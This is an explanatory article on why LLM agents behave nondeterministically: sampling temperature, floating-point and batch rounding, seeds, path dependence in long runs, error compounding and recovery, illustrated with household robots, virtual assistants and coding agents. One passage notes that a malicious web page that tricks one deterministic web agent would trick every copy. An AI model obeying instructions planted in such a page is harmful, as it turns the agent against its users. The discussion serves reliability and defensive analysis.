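# Safety of stochastic LLM agents in robotics, virtual assistants and web automation

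## How an LLM agent chooses its next action

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every fragment of text that could come next. A chatbot uses such a model to write replies for a person to read. An LLM agent uses the same kind of model to choose an action, receives the result and chooses again until the task ends. The available actions depend on what the builders have connected to the model. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on specifying and enforcing safety rules for such systems, lists tool calls, sub-tasks and robotic actions. It names healthcare, customer service and autonomous driving among the fields where agents already operate.

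Three common kinds of LLM agent are robots, virtual assistants and web agents. A household robot fetches objects and works appliances. A virtual assistant reads and sends email, keeps a calendar and perhaps pays bills. A web agent operates a browser much as a person would, clicking and typing to fill in forms. Unlike most older automation, all three choose their actions partly by chance. The same instruction, given twice, can lead to different actions, so one successful test is weaker evidence about the next attempt than it would be for a lift or a dishwasher.

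### One pass through the loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and other agents follow much the same pattern. For example, a user might ask a virtual assistant with access to a calendar and an inbox to move a Thursday meeting with Dana to Friday.

The program first assembles a prompt from the developer's standing instructions, descriptions of the tools the model may call, and the user's request. It then splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. The model computes a score for every token in that vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities, and the software draws one token. The software appends that token to the text, and the model repeats the computation until the output is complete.

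The program then reads the output. If it is a message to the user, the work is over. If it is a request for a tool, such as a calendar search for Dana on Thursday, the program carries out the search and appends the result to the prompt. If the search returns two meetings with Dana, the model receives the whole text again with the two meetings at the end. It then produces its next output, which might be a question to the user or a request to move the first meeting. One execution, from the instruction to the end, is a *run*.

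The prompt contains all the information the model has about its current task. Bolin explains that Codex sends the full conversation with every request, so the server does not have to store earlier requests. But an agent can make hundreds of tool calls before it reports back, and every model has a context window, a maximum number of tokens it can handle in one call. When the conversation passes a set length, Codex replaces the history with a shorter version. Any fact left out of that version no longer affects the model's next action, even if it is still true.

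### Scores, probabilities and temperature

The step from scores to probabilities uses a function with the name softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and $T$ is the *temperature*, a setting that spreads or concentrates the probabilities before the draw. The resulting probabilities are positive and add up to one.

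Suppose that only two tokens have any real chance of being chosen in the case of Dana's two meetings. "Ask", with a score of 2, would begin a question to the user, and "move", with a score of 0, would begin a change to the calendar. At temperature 1 the weights are $e^2 \approx 7.39$ and $e^0 = 1$, so "ask" has a probability of 7.39/8.39, or about 88%, and "move" has about 12%. At temperature 0.5, dividing by the temperature doubles the scores to 4 and 0, so the weights become about 54.6 and 1 and the probabilities about 98% and 2%. At temperature 2 the scores become 1 and 0, and the probabilities are about 73% and 27%.

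The two options have the same scores and ranking in all three cases, but how often the assistant picks the lower-ranked one varies. *The Token Not Taken* (2026), a paper on randomness in AI agents, distinguishes a greedy decoder, which always takes the most probable token, from a sampling decoder, which can pick any token with a positive probability. With a sampling decoder at temperature 1, this assistant changes the calendar without asking in about one run out of eight. Someone who tries it once will probably see it ask, and may conclude that it always does.

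As the temperature approaches zero, all of the probability shifts to the top-scored token, which is why *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) treats zero as equivalent to deterministic decoding. In practice, Anthropic's *Migration guide* for Claude developers warns that temperature zero "never guaranteed identical outputs", so the setting reduces variation but does not eliminate it.

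On some of the newest models, developers cannot make an agent less random by lowering the temperature. From Claude Opus 4.7 onward, Anthropic returns an error for any temperature other than the default. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the temperature setting unless they have switched off the model's reasoning, which they cannot do on GPT-6 Astra. Developers who run an open model on their own machines can still lower the temperature.

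### From tokens to actions

Temperature affects the choice of each token, but safety depends on the whole action, which usually takes many tokens to write. Each token's probability depends on the tokens before it, and *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives the probability of a whole output as the product of these probabilities. If a calendar command takes 20 tokens and the most likely token has a probability of 98% at every position, the probability of choosing the most likely token every time is $0.98^{20}$, or about 67%. At least one token will differ in the remaining third of cases.

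Much of that difference is harmless. *DORA Explorer* (2026), a paper on how to make agents try more varied actions, notes that the software can read two differently worded outputs as the same action, and that some outputs are invalid. A higher temperature therefore makes the text more varied, but not necessarily the behavior. A small difference in text can also change the action, since one token may separate "archive" from "delete", or a payment of 100 from a payment of 1000. The probability of an action is the sum of the probabilities of every output that the software would read as that action.

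Many agents write out some reasoning before they act. *BACAM* (2026) describes each step as three draws in sequence: the reasoning given the history, the action given the history and that reasoning, and the environment's response. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, thinking is always on in that model, so developers cannot remove the reasoning step.

An agent's reasoning can greatly affect which action it takes. Suppose a user asks an assistant to clean up an inbox. In nine runs out of ten, the agent concludes that the user wants old messages archived, and it then deletes them 1% of the time. In the tenth run, it concludes that "clean up" means delete, and it deletes them 90% of the time. The overall probability of deletion is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.9, or about 10%, and most of that comes from the runs in which the agent takes "clean up" to mean delete. An engineer who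 looked only at the point where the word "delete" appears would find a probability of 1% or 90%, depending on the run, because the agent has already interpreted the request by then.

An agent's *action distribution* gives the probability of each action it could take in a given situation. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) formally describes the agent as having a policy that maps the history of the interaction to a probability distribution over actions. The policy uses the history because the agent cannot observe the full state of the world directly. For example, a camera does not show what is behind a cupboard door. The distribution is not written down anywhere, so the practical way to estimate it is to start the agent from the same point many times and count how often it takes each action.

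A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions in a run. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, a paper on monitoring agents while they work, write it as a chain in which each action carries the system from one state to the next:

$$\tau = \langle v_0 \xrightarrow{a_1} v_1 \xrightarrow{a_2} v_2 \dots \rangle$$

Both the agent and its surroundings shape this chain. The probability of a trajectory is the product of the agent's probability for each action and the world's probability for each response. Even an agent that always made the same choice in the same situation would therefore follow different trajectories if a website added a banner or somebody moved a mug.

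### The loop in a robot, an assistant and a web agent

A virtual assistant works almost entirely with text. The calendar returns a list, the inbox returns messages, and the assistant acts by sending short structured commands to those programs. A web agent receives images of the page. *STEP* (2025) describes an agent that receives the task, the history so far and a screenshot, then produces text from which the software extracts an action, such as clicking at a certain position or typing some words. The software executes the action, takes a new screenshot and repeats the process. Errors can occur at any of these points. For example, the model may misread a button, or the page may change between the screenshot and the click.

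In a household robot, the model typically chooses actions such as "pick up the pot" or "turn on the left burner", and separate control software moves the arm. Cameras and other sensors supply the result. The loop is the same, but a kitchen can change between the model's actions, while a calendar mostly stays the same until somebody edits it. For example, water on a stove keeps heating while the model processes another task.

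Wang and colleagues base their main example on this fact. The example is invented, and it is useful because nothing in it looks like a mistake. A user tells a household robot, "Prepare dinner while I answer the phone." The robot fills a pot and turns on the stove. While the water heats, it receives a second request, to fetch a parcel from the front porch. The robot treats this as a separate task and leaves the kitchen to get the parcel. A household safety rule allows the robot no more than ten minutes outside the kitchen with the stove on.

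Turning on a stove is a normal part of cooking, and fetching a parcel is what the user asked for, so a checker that looked at each action by itself would have no reason to stop either one. The danger comes from the sequence, and it grows the longer the pot is left unattended. Dantas and colleagues describe the general pattern as effects that are "individually plausible yet collectively catastrophic". Here, the robot failed to turn off the burner or return to the stove in time. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026) is about unfulfilled obligations of this sort.

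A *violation* is an action or state that breaks a stated safety rule, whether or not the task succeeds. The robot commits one as soon as the ten-minute limit passes. This violation is a state, since the robot may be standing still on the porch at that moment, and it counts even if dinner turns out well. If nobody had stated the limit, there would be no violation, even though the pot would be just as hot.

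When the second request arrives, the robot's next action depends partly on chance. In one run, its reasoning mentions the stove, and it switches the burner off before leaving. In another, its reasoning mentions only the parcel, and it leaves the burner on. Both could be draws from the same action distribution, so a demonstration that happened to end with the burner off would not reveal that the robot might leave it on.

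### Random, unreliable and unpredictable

An agent is *random* when its runs differ, *unreliable* when its runs often fail, and *unpredictable* when nobody can tell beforehand which runs will fail. It can have any one of these properties without the other two.

An assistant can vary its actions at random and still book the right meeting every time, for example by sometimes searching the inbox before the calendar and sometimes the calendar before the inbox. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures whether an agent reaches the same outcome separately from whether it takes a similar path. The paper still considers variation in the path a drawback, because it makes an agent's conduct harder to audit and changes how the agent can fail.

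A web agent that always reads dates with the month first is unreliable but consistent. On a site that puts the day first, it will misread 5 March as 3 May on every attempt. It may fail half of its tasks if half of them involve such sites, but repeated runs do not differ, and anyone who notices the pattern can avoid using it on those sites.

The remaining case, which is easier to overlook, is a deterministic agent whose rare failures are hard to predict. A kitchen robot might always behave the same way in the same scene and do its job correctly in 999 kitchens out of 1,000, but in the last one mistake a particular bottle of cleaning fluid for cooking oil. The robot is not random, and by most standards it is reliable, but nobody knows it will fail in that kitchen until somebody puts the bottle on the counter. Removing all randomness from an agent would not prevent this kind of failure.

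An average success rate does not distinguish these cases. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent that fails predictably on certain tasks has the same rate as one that fails equally often at random. Drawing on practice in aviation and nuclear power, they also argue that predictable failures are better than rarer ones that nobody can foresee. That seems right when somebody can act on the forecast, as with the misread dates, but it is less obvious when the predictable failures are frequent and the owner cannot avoid the tasks that cause them.

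Predictability also comes in degrees, because knowing how often an agent fails is different from knowing when it will fail. Rabanser and colleagues measure *calibration*, the agreement between stated confidence and the observed rate of success, separately from *discrimination*, whether confidence is higher in runs that succeed than in runs that fail. An agent that reports 88% confidence before every run and succeeds in 88% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't help identify which runs will fail. The overall rate might be enough for an insurer covering ten thousand robots, but a person deciding whether to leave the house this evening needs to know whether that evening's run is likely to fail.

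A violation can become predictable partway through a task. Before the second request, nobody can say whether the robot at the stove will break the ten-minute rule. Eight minutes into the errand, with the burner on and the robot still at the far end of the garden, the violation is easy to predict, and there is still time to switch off the stove remotely or ask a person for help. Wang and colleagues name the facts that somebody would have to track: the state of the stove, the robot's location and the time it has spent outside the kitchen.

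## Why identical runs differ

A household robot given the same instruction twice can leave the burner on in one run and switch it off in the next. *Nondeterminism* means that the same input can give different outputs, whatever the cause. In an LLM agent, it can come from the random draw of tokens, rounding on the server that runs the model, changes in the tools and surroundings, or unannounced changes to the model or its instructions. Engineers can remove some of this variation, usually by giving up speed, but researchers disagree about whether they should.

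### Random draws and seeds

Random token selection is the easiest source of variation to control. Software usually selects tokens using a pseudorandom number generator, which turns a starting number, the *seed*, into a sequence of numbers that look random. The same seed always gives the same sequence, so a developer who fixes the seed can get the same choices at any temperature, as long as nothing else changes between runs.

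LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), a post about the open-source serving program SGLang, describes one way to do this. For each token $i$, the software computes a random-looking number $g_i$ from the seed, adds it to the token's score and takes the token with the highest total:

$$\text{next token} = \arg\max_i \left(\frac{z_i}{T} + g_i\right)$$

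If the numbers added to the scores $z_i$ follow a Gumbel distribution, each token is chosen with its softmax probability. The choices vary between seeds, and reusing a seed reproduces them only if the scores are also the same. On a shared server, the scores often differ slightly between runs.

### Rounding and batches

Computers store most fractions in floating point, a format with a fixed number of digits and an exponent that places the decimal point. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post that Horace He wrote with the lab in September 2025, explains the consequences with a format that keeps three digits. The sum of 1230 and 23.4 is 1253.4, but the computer can only store 1250. Because each addition may lose digits, the order of the additions matters. The post's more extreme example adds 0.1, $10^{20}$ and $-10^{20}$:

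$$(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20} = 0 \qquad\qquad 0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20}) = 0.1$$

In the first sum, 0.1 is too small to change any of the digits the computer keeps for $10^{20}$, so it disappears. In the second, the two large numbers cancel before the computer adds 0.1.

A language model computes each score by adding long lists of numbers, so adding them in a different order can change the score's last digits. Thinking Machines Lab disputes a common explanation for why the order changes, which is that a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that usually runs these models, does many additions at once and combines the results in whatever order they finish. The lab argues that this does not happen in ordinary text generation. In its test, a GPU multiplied the same two large matrices 1,000 times, and every result matched to the last bit.

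The order depends instead on how many requests the server is handling. A server groups requests from different users into a *batch* and computes them together. When the batch is large, each GPU core can compute a whole sum, but a small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and then adds the partial results. Grouping the same numbers differently can change the last digits of the total. The server would produce the same outputs if it received exactly the same set of requests again, but users can't control what other people send, so the variation looks random to them.

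Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, found the same pattern in a small open model. The top-ranked next token never changed when they ran each text alone twice, but it changed at 62 of 32,640 positions when they ran the same texts in a batch of 32. At all 62, the top two scores had been less than 0.05 apart.

A rounding difference can change an agent's action when two tokens have nearly equal scores. At temperature zero, the software picks the highest-scoring token, however small its lead. If an assistant's scores for "archive" and "delete" are almost equal, a change in the last digit can put "delete" first, and the model then continues the command from that word.

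Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens and first differed at Feynman's place of birth, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". That difference is harmless, but the answers diverged further after it.

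The lab then made the operations *batch invariant*, rewriting them so that a request's additions happen in the same order whatever the batch size. For matrix multiplication, the new software always divides the work in the same way, which reduces speed by about 20% compared with the standard library. For attention, the operation that relates each token to earlier ones, it cuts the text into pieces of a fixed size, whereas ordinary software chooses the number of pieces to keep the cores busy. For example, it divides 1,000 tokens into three pieces of 256 and one of 232. With these changes, all 1,000 answers were identical.

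The fix makes the server slower. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 short outputs took 26 seconds with ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds with a better attention operation. LMSYS later reported an average slowdown of about 34% for SGLang. The fix can also slow responses for users who don't need identical outputs. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a test in which a server handled 11 requests at once. When one of them required deterministic output, all 11 had to go through the slower operations, and the server's total speed fell by 56%. The paper proposes generating text at normal speed, then checking the tokens of the requests that need determinism and redoing any that fail. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), a paper on reproducible AI systems, this method's overhead is roughly proportional to the share of traffic that needs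 the checks.

Reusing earlier computations can also change the order of additions. To save time, a server may keep its computations for the beginning of a prompt and reuse them when the same beginning arrives again. It then processes fewer tokens in one pass, which can change the rounding. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) studies this effect with requests sent one at a time, which rules out other users' requests as the cause. Prompt reuse is especially relevant to agents, because most of each prompt repeats the one before. The paper points out that SGLang's speed tests ran with this kind of reuse switched off, so they don't show how much determinism would slow an agent that relies on reuse.

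*CoRun* (2026) proposes padding requests so that the computation always has the same shape. With a fixed seed and a temperature of 0.6, each of the 32 test prompts produced the same tokens when run alone as in a batch of 32, on all three models tested. However, the test generated at most eight tokens per prompt, far fewer than an agent usually writes before it acts.

### Precision and near-ties

Keeping more digits also reduces the effect of rounding. Most language models run in BF16, a 16-bit format with 7 bits for the digits of a number. FP16 has 10 such bits and FP32 has 23. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li et al., 2025) tested all three formats at temperature zero, using four open models on mathematics and programming problems under 12 hardware settings. The settings varied the type of GPU (two types), the number of GPUs (two or four) and the batch size (8, 16 or 32).

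Accuracy varied most for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. These are its results on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems:

| Format | Bits for digits | Standard deviation of accuracy across settings | Average standard deviation of answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 7 | 9.15 points | 9,190 tokens |
| FP16 | 10 | 5.74 points | 5,990 tokens |
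| FP32 | 23 | 0 | 0 |

With only 30 problems, each answer is worth 3.3 points, so a standard deviation of 9.15 points equals slightly under three answers. The differences in length are harder to attribute to the small number of problems. The same hardware changes altered the length of answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model without long reasoning, by only about 211 tokens, although its answers also had a much lower length limit.

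On a larger set of mathematics problems, the wording of over 90% of the reasoning model's answers differed between settings in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32. Yet its accuracy in BF16 had a standard deviation of only about one point, so most of these differences had little effect on the overall share of correct answers. This is reassuring for someone ranking models, but less so for the owner of an agent, who is affected by each individual run.

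Yuan and colleagues also examined the points where answers diverged. At one such point, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% under one setting. Under another, "have" was slightly ahead, at 46.65% to 46.64%. FP32 prevents most of these reversals but doubles memory use and running time. Their compromise, LayerCast, stores the model in 16 bits and calculates in 32. It kept the share of differing answers below 3.4% and used 34% less memory than FP32.

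Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured the probabilities themselves instead of waiting for the text to change. They ran four open models in BF16, 50 times per setting, on chips from NVIDIA and Huawei. Probabilities between about 0.2 and 0.8 varied most from run to run, and those near 0 or 1 hardly moved. The scores behind them varied by similar amounts throughout, so the difference comes from the softmax function. With only two candidate tokens, the probability $p$ of the first depends on the gap between their scores, $z_1 - z_2$, and at temperature 1 its sensitivity to that gap is:

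$$\frac{dp}{d(z_1 - z_2)} = p(1-p)$$

Rounding changes the probability most when $p$ is one half, which means the agent is undecided between two options. If rounding widens the gap by 0.1, a probability of 50% rises to 52.5%, but a probability of 98% rises only to about 98.2%. Fu and colleagues suggest that developers could estimate how much rounding affects an agent from the probabilities in a single run, without repeating it many times.

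They also conclude that rounding can have a substantial effect when the temperature is above zero. For a single choice, this seems less worrying than the effect at temperature zero. An agent that samples between two equally likely actions already takes each half the time, and a shift of two or three percentage points barely changes that. At temperature zero, rounding can switch the agent completely from one action to the other, and its developer may have chosen that setting precisely to prevent variation.

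Studies disagree about how batch size affects variation between runs, so they don't point developers to a batch size that avoids the problem. Fu and colleagues found more variation in larger batches, Yuan and colleagues found more in smaller ones, and Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found almost no effect between batch sizes of 2 and 64. They used different models, chips and software, any of which could explain the disagreement. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty also found that variation in one small model depended on text length. The model showed no variation on 512-token texts at any of the three batch sizes tested, but on 384-token texts, batches of 8 or 16 slightly changed the gap between the top two scores at more than half of the positions. A developer who tested only the longer texts would wrongly conclude that the system was deterministic.

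The same two researchers tried to train a model to have fewer near-ties. They added a penalty to the usual training objective, $L_{CE}$, whenever the gap between the top two scores, $\ell^{(1)}$ and $\ell^{(2)}$, was smaller than a margin $m$:

$$L = L_{CE} + \lambda \max\left(0,\; m - (\ell^{(1)} - \ell^{(2)})\right)$$

Here $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. The value of $m$ is twice the 99.9th percentile of the measured changes in the gap caused by rounding.

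Compared with ordinary fine-tuning on the same school mathematics problems, the penalty reduced the number of changed tokens by 35%. The share of answers that differed between running alone and running in a batch fell from 53.8% to 38.1%, but accuracy also fell, from 35.9% to 33.1%. The remaining changes occurred at gaps as wide as before, so the training made changes rarer but did not rule them out. The benefit did not carry over from mathematics to programming, and all the trained models had about half a billion parameters or fewer, tiny by current standards. Using this method in agents also calls for caution, because the penalty widens the lead of whichever token already ranks first, even if that token is wrong.

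### Changes in tools and surroundings

Even a repeatable model can act differently when its tools return something different. A calendar search may return the same two meetings in a different order, a website may show a new price, or a slow connection may produce an error message instead of a result. A robot's camera image changes with the light.

Batch-invariant software can't remove this kind of variation. To repeat a run exactly, a developer has to record every tool result and feed the recordings back to the model. This works until the agent takes an action it did not take in the original run, because there is no recorded result for that action. For a virtual assistant, a developer can build a copy of the calendar and inbox that starts each run in the same state. It is much harder to return a robot's physical surroundings, such as a kitchen, to exactly the same state.

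### Changes to the model or prompt

The agent itself can also change between runs. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) warn in *Stochastic CHAOS* that cloud providers may update a model without changing its name. They cite OpenAI documentation from 2024, which says that identical requests may give slightly different outputs over time and describes a "system fingerprint" to help developers track changes. Updates to chips, drivers and serving software can also change outputs. *Same Request, Different Answer* cites a study in which benchmark scores moved by up to 16.6 points when only the serving software changed.

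The prompt can also change without the user's knowledge. Suppose a developer replaces the standing instruction "confirm before deleting" with "avoid unnecessary questions". The user types the same sentence as yesterday, but the assistant now deletes messages without asking first.

Unlike sampling, a change of this kind alters the action distribution itself, so the results of earlier tests may no longer apply. For example, a hundred successful runs in March are weak evidence that an agent will succeed in April if the provider replaced the model in between. To guard against this, developers can keep a fixed copy of an open model, or record versions and repeat their tests whenever one changes.

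### Should agents be deterministic?

*The Token Not Taken* treats seeds and batch-invariant serving as remedies for different causes of variation. An exact replay needs both, as well as recorded tool results and an unchanged model. Exact replay is mainly useful for investigating failures. An ordinary log shows what an agent did, but with an exact replay an investigator can also change one detail, such as removing the second meeting with Dana from the search results, and see whether the assistant still moves the wrong one. With a random agent, it would take many runs to tell whether that detail had made the difference.

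Investigators can count on an exact replay only if the original run was deterministic. Nobody knows beforehand which run will end in an accident, so an operator who wants to be able to replay any accident has to use the slower deterministic mode for every run. LMSYS recommends its deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility, and *LLM-42* suggests that the loss of speed may be why few companies use such modes for ordinary service. Customers who access a model over the internet can't install batch-invariant software on the provider's machines.

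Determinism also helps much more with reproducing failures than with preventing them. A deterministic assistant might archive old messages whenever its user writes "clean up my inbox" and delete them whenever the user writes "clean out my inbox". Both responses are repeatable, but a user who has only tried the first wording has no warning that the second deletes messages. A new email or a different date can also change which of two nearly tied options the model picks, just as rounding can. Since a real inbox is rarely the same twice, a deterministic agent could still surprise its user every day.

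Joshi and colleagues go further and argue that deterministic testing can make a system look safer than it is. Suppose a model has a probability $q$ of giving a harmful output to a certain prompt. If the outputs are independent, the chance of at least one harmful output in $k$ attempts is:

$$1 - (1-q)^k$$

If an agent has a 1% chance of producing an unsafe output on each attempt, the chance of at least one unsafe output in 16 attempts is about 15%. Those attempts can be separate runs by different users. If the most probable output is safe, a test at temperature zero will produce it every time and won't detect the risk. The paper therefore recommends that developers aim for stable frequencies of outcomes rather than identical text.

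The formula is sound, and it is a good reason not to certify a randomly sampling agent on the basis of one run at temperature zero. The paper's experiments add less support, since the captions of its main result tables on reasoning and harmful outputs refer to simulations. The argument also depends on the agent being tested under one setting and used under another. If the agent runs deterministically in use, its less probable outputs to the tested prompt never appear, so the test has measured the right thing. Users will still send other prompts, and the solution is to test many variations of the input.

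A more basic objection is that determinism does not require temperature zero. Joshi and colleagues define their strictest form of determinism to exclude sampling, and they compare a single output at temperature zero with many sampled outputs. But the seeded methods in SGLang and *CoRun* make sampling repeatable. A developer could run an agent with 1,000 different seeds, count the harmful outcomes, and then replay any run exactly. This would give both the replays that investigators need and the frequencies that Joshi and colleagues want. They accept that deterministic modes are indispensable for debugging and for checking whether an update has broken something, and object mainly to making determinism the default.

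Their strongest objection to that default is that once an attacker finds an input that makes a deterministic system misbehave, the same input will work every time. For example, a malicious web page that tricks one copy of a web agent would trick every other copy that received the same input, while a randomly sampling agent might resist on some visits. Repeatability also helps defenders, who can reproduce the attack on the first try and check whether their fix stops it, but only after they learn of the attack. By then it may have worked on many users.

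## How small differences grow over a long task

A random draw or a rounding difference may change only one word of an agent's output. But that word becomes part of the model's input for every later word, so a small difference early in a run can lead to a different plan. This is called *path dependence* because what the agent does next depends on its earlier steps.

Tool results can widen a small difference between runs. Suppose the assistant that is moving Dana's meeting searches the calendar for "Dana" in one run and "Dana Thursday" in another. The first search returns six meetings and the second returns two, so the model works from different facts in each run. Once it moves a meeting, the calendar has changed, and later searches will return different results too. But runs can also converge again. If both searches return the right meeting and the assistant picks it both times, the difference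 in wording has no lasting effect.

### Where runs of a coding agent split

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured how much repeated runs of coding agents differ. The agents worked on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems from the website GitHub, where automated tests decide whether a repair works. The study combined three open models (Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview and Devstral-2) with two scaffolds, the programs that run the loop around a model. Each combination went through the whole set ten times at temperature zero and ten times at the temperature the model's developers suggest, for a total of 60,000 runs.

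For any one agent and temperature, the best and worst of the ten passes differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. For example, DeepSWE-preview with the simpler scaffold solved between 28.8% and 32.4% of the problems at temperature 1. Temperature zero never reduced the variation between passes and sometimes increased it. With the simpler scaffold, it also lowered DeepSWE-preview's average score from 31.4% to 20.4%, although Devstral-2 did about equally well at both temperatures.

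These ranges understate how much individual runs vary, because a lucky success on one problem cancels an unlucky failure on another. With the other scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of the problems on an average attempt. In five attempts, it would solve 52.9% of them at least once but only 15.5% every time, so it would both succeed and fail on more than a third of the problems.

The researchers also compared runs token by token. With the simpler scaffold, two runs of DeepSWE-preview first differed at a median of token 5 at the default temperature and token 56 at temperature zero. For Qwen3-32B, the medians were tokens 9 and 32. The first difference typically fell within the first 1% of the run.

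In one pair of runs at temperature zero, Qwen3-32B had to change the code that splits long lists into pages in Django, a web framework. The runs were identical for 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The first run searched only one file, which was the right one, but inserted the new code in the wrong place and broke the program. The second searched a whole directory, examined more of the code and solved the problem.

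This example shows how a change of wording can lead to a different action, but it does not prove that the 94th token decided the outcome. The first run could still have put the code in the right place after its narrower search. To find out, an experimenter would have to restart the agent many times from each side of the split and compare the success rates. The timing of the first difference seems to matter little. Setting the temperature to zero delayed it about tenfold for DeepSWE-preview, but the scores varied as much as before. Most early differences are probably harmless, and the choices that decide a run may come much later. Bjarnason and colleagues expect results to vary more on longer tasks, but they did not test this directly.

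All of these tasks involve code, but the mechanism should also apply to assistants, web agents and robots, because their prompts accumulate earlier actions and results too. The numbers will probably differ, since the position of the first difference depends on how predictable an agent's opening words are. Both scaffolds also kept the full conversation, whereas some agents replace old history with a summary that may differ between runs. A coding agent can run a test and restore a damaged file, but an assistant cannot take back an email that someone has already read.

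### The compounding formula

A simple formula gives a first estimate of how errors add up. Suppose that an agent makes an error with probability $p$ at every step, that the errors are independent and that any error ruins the run. The chance that a run of $n$ steps succeeds is then:

$$P(\text{success}) = (1-p)^n$$

With a 1% error rate per step, the chance of completing 100 steps without an error is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the chance drops below one half at 69 steps. Halving the error rate to 0.5% raises the chance over 100 steps to 61%, and reaching 90% would require an error rate of about 0.1%.

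*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on agents that perform long tasks, treats this formula as a useful starting point that experiments have not confirmed. Agents can repair some of their errors, and errors often occur together.

### Recovery

To allow for repairs, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* models a run as being in one of three states: clean, contaminated by an error that the agent could still repair, or permanently failed. At each step, a clean run picks up an error with probability $q$, and a contaminated run becomes clean again with probability $r$ or fails with probability $b$.

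As an example, the paper sets $q$ = 3% and $b$ = 5%. Over 100 steps, the agent avoids failure in 11% of runs if it never repairs an error, 44% if it has a 10% chance of repairing the error at each step, and 77% if that chance is 50%. The simple formula gives 5% for the same 3% error rate. An agent that often makes mistakes can therefore still be fairly dependable if it notices and corrects them quickly.

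How often agents recover from a mistake depends heavily on the task. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 runs of agents that repaired software, worked in a computer terminal or analyzed biological data. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each run. After that mistake, the agents still completed the task 30.5% of the time overall, but the rate was 72% for software repair and 19% for terminal work.

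The software agents usually overlooked their mistakes until a failing test or an error message exposed them, and a passing test then confirmed the repair. The terminal agents usually noticed that something was wrong but had no comparable way to check a correction. Across the study, agents noticed only about one mistake in seven when nothing had visibly broken.

A virtual assistant is probably more like the terminal agents, since no test fails when it moves the wrong meeting. *ReflectPO* (2026) reports poor recovery on two benchmarks of multi-turn tool-use tasks. Qwen3-8B, a small model, made errors in 79% of its runs on one benchmark and 96% on the other. It corrected every error in only 14% of the runs with errors. Correcting every error is a stricter standard than completing the task, and another language model judged the errors, so this figure is not directly comparable with the 30.5%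 that Rahman and colleagues found.

### Errors that come in clusters

Errors also cluster strongly in the annotations. After a correct step, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time in software repair and 5.3% in terminal work. After a wrong step, the rates were 40.4% and 58.1%. Rahman and colleagues conclude that errors spread, as when an agent edits the wrong file and then builds on that edit. This is plausible, but part of the increase may arise because some tasks are hard throughout, so errors would cluster in them even if no error caused another.

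When errors cluster in certain tasks, error-free runs are more common than the simple formula predicts. Suppose an agent makes no errors on nine tasks out of ten and gets 10% of the steps wrong on the tenth. Its average error rate is 1% per step, yet about 90% of its 100-step runs contain no error, while the formula predicts 37%.

Errors can also depend on each other in a way that makes error-free runs rarer. Suppose an agent replaces its history with a summary once in every 100-step run, always loses a fact it needs, and makes exactly one error as a result. Its average error rate is again 1% per step, but every run contains an error. The average error rate per step therefore doesn't reliably predict how many long runs will succeed. *The Horizon Gap* describes the outcomes of long tasks as bimodal, meaning that a run tends to either go well or go badly wrong, and adds that researchers cannot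 yet reliably predict what triggers the bad ones.

Better design can also keep errors from adding up. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that breaks a task into the smallest possible steps and corrects errors along the way. Under the simple formula, even an error rate of one in a million per step gives only a 37% chance of finishing a million steps without an error.

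A majority vote is one way to correct errors. If a model answers each step three times and each answer has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, two or more answers will be wrong only about 0.03% of the time. The chance of getting all 100 steps of a task right then rises from 37% to 97%. But if the model makes the same mistake all three times, the vote does not help.

### Bias and variance

Statisticians separate repeated mistakes from inconsistent ones by splitting error into *bias* and *variance*. Bias is the gap between the average output and the correct one, and variance measures how widely the outputs spread around their average. For a numerical output $f$ and a correct value $y$, where $E$ means the average over many runs:

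$$E[(f-y)^2] = \underbrace{(E[f]-y)^2}_{\text{bias}^2} + \underbrace{E[(f-E[f])^2]}_{\text{variance}}$$

Suppose a kitchen robot should pour 200 ml of water. If it always pours 230 ml, its squared bias is 900 and its variance is zero. If it pours 170 ml half the time and 230 ml the other half, its average is correct, so its bias is zero and its variance is 900. The average squared error is 900 in both cases, but the robot makes the same error every time only in the first. If the robot pours 200 ml and 240 ml equally often, its squared bias and variance are both 400.

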